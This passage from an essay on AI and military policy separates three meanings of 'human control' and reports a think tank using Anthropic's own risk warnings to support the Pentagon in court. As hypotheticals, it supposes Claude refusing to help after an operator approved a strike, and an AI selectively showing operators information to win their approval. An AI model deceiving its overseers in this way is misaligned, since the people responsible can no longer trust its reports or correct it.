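The phrase "human control" makes the confusion worse because people in this debate use it in at least three senses. In the polls on lethal force, it means that a person approves each killing. For the Pentagon, it means that the armed forces, not a supplier, decide what the software will do. For safety researchers, it means that an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. A weapon could be under human control in the first sense but not the second if an operator approved a strike and Claude refused to help. It could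 be under control in the first two senses but not the third if the AI had learned to show its operators only the information that would make them approve. So the eight in ten Americans who say that a human should make the final decision have expressed a clear view, but only about the first sense.

Warnings about catastrophe can also end up supporting the military's side. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Donald Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case, citing the company's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses to the world. Anthropic has presented these dangers as a reason for caution, but the think tank used them to argue for letting the Pentagon blacklist the company.
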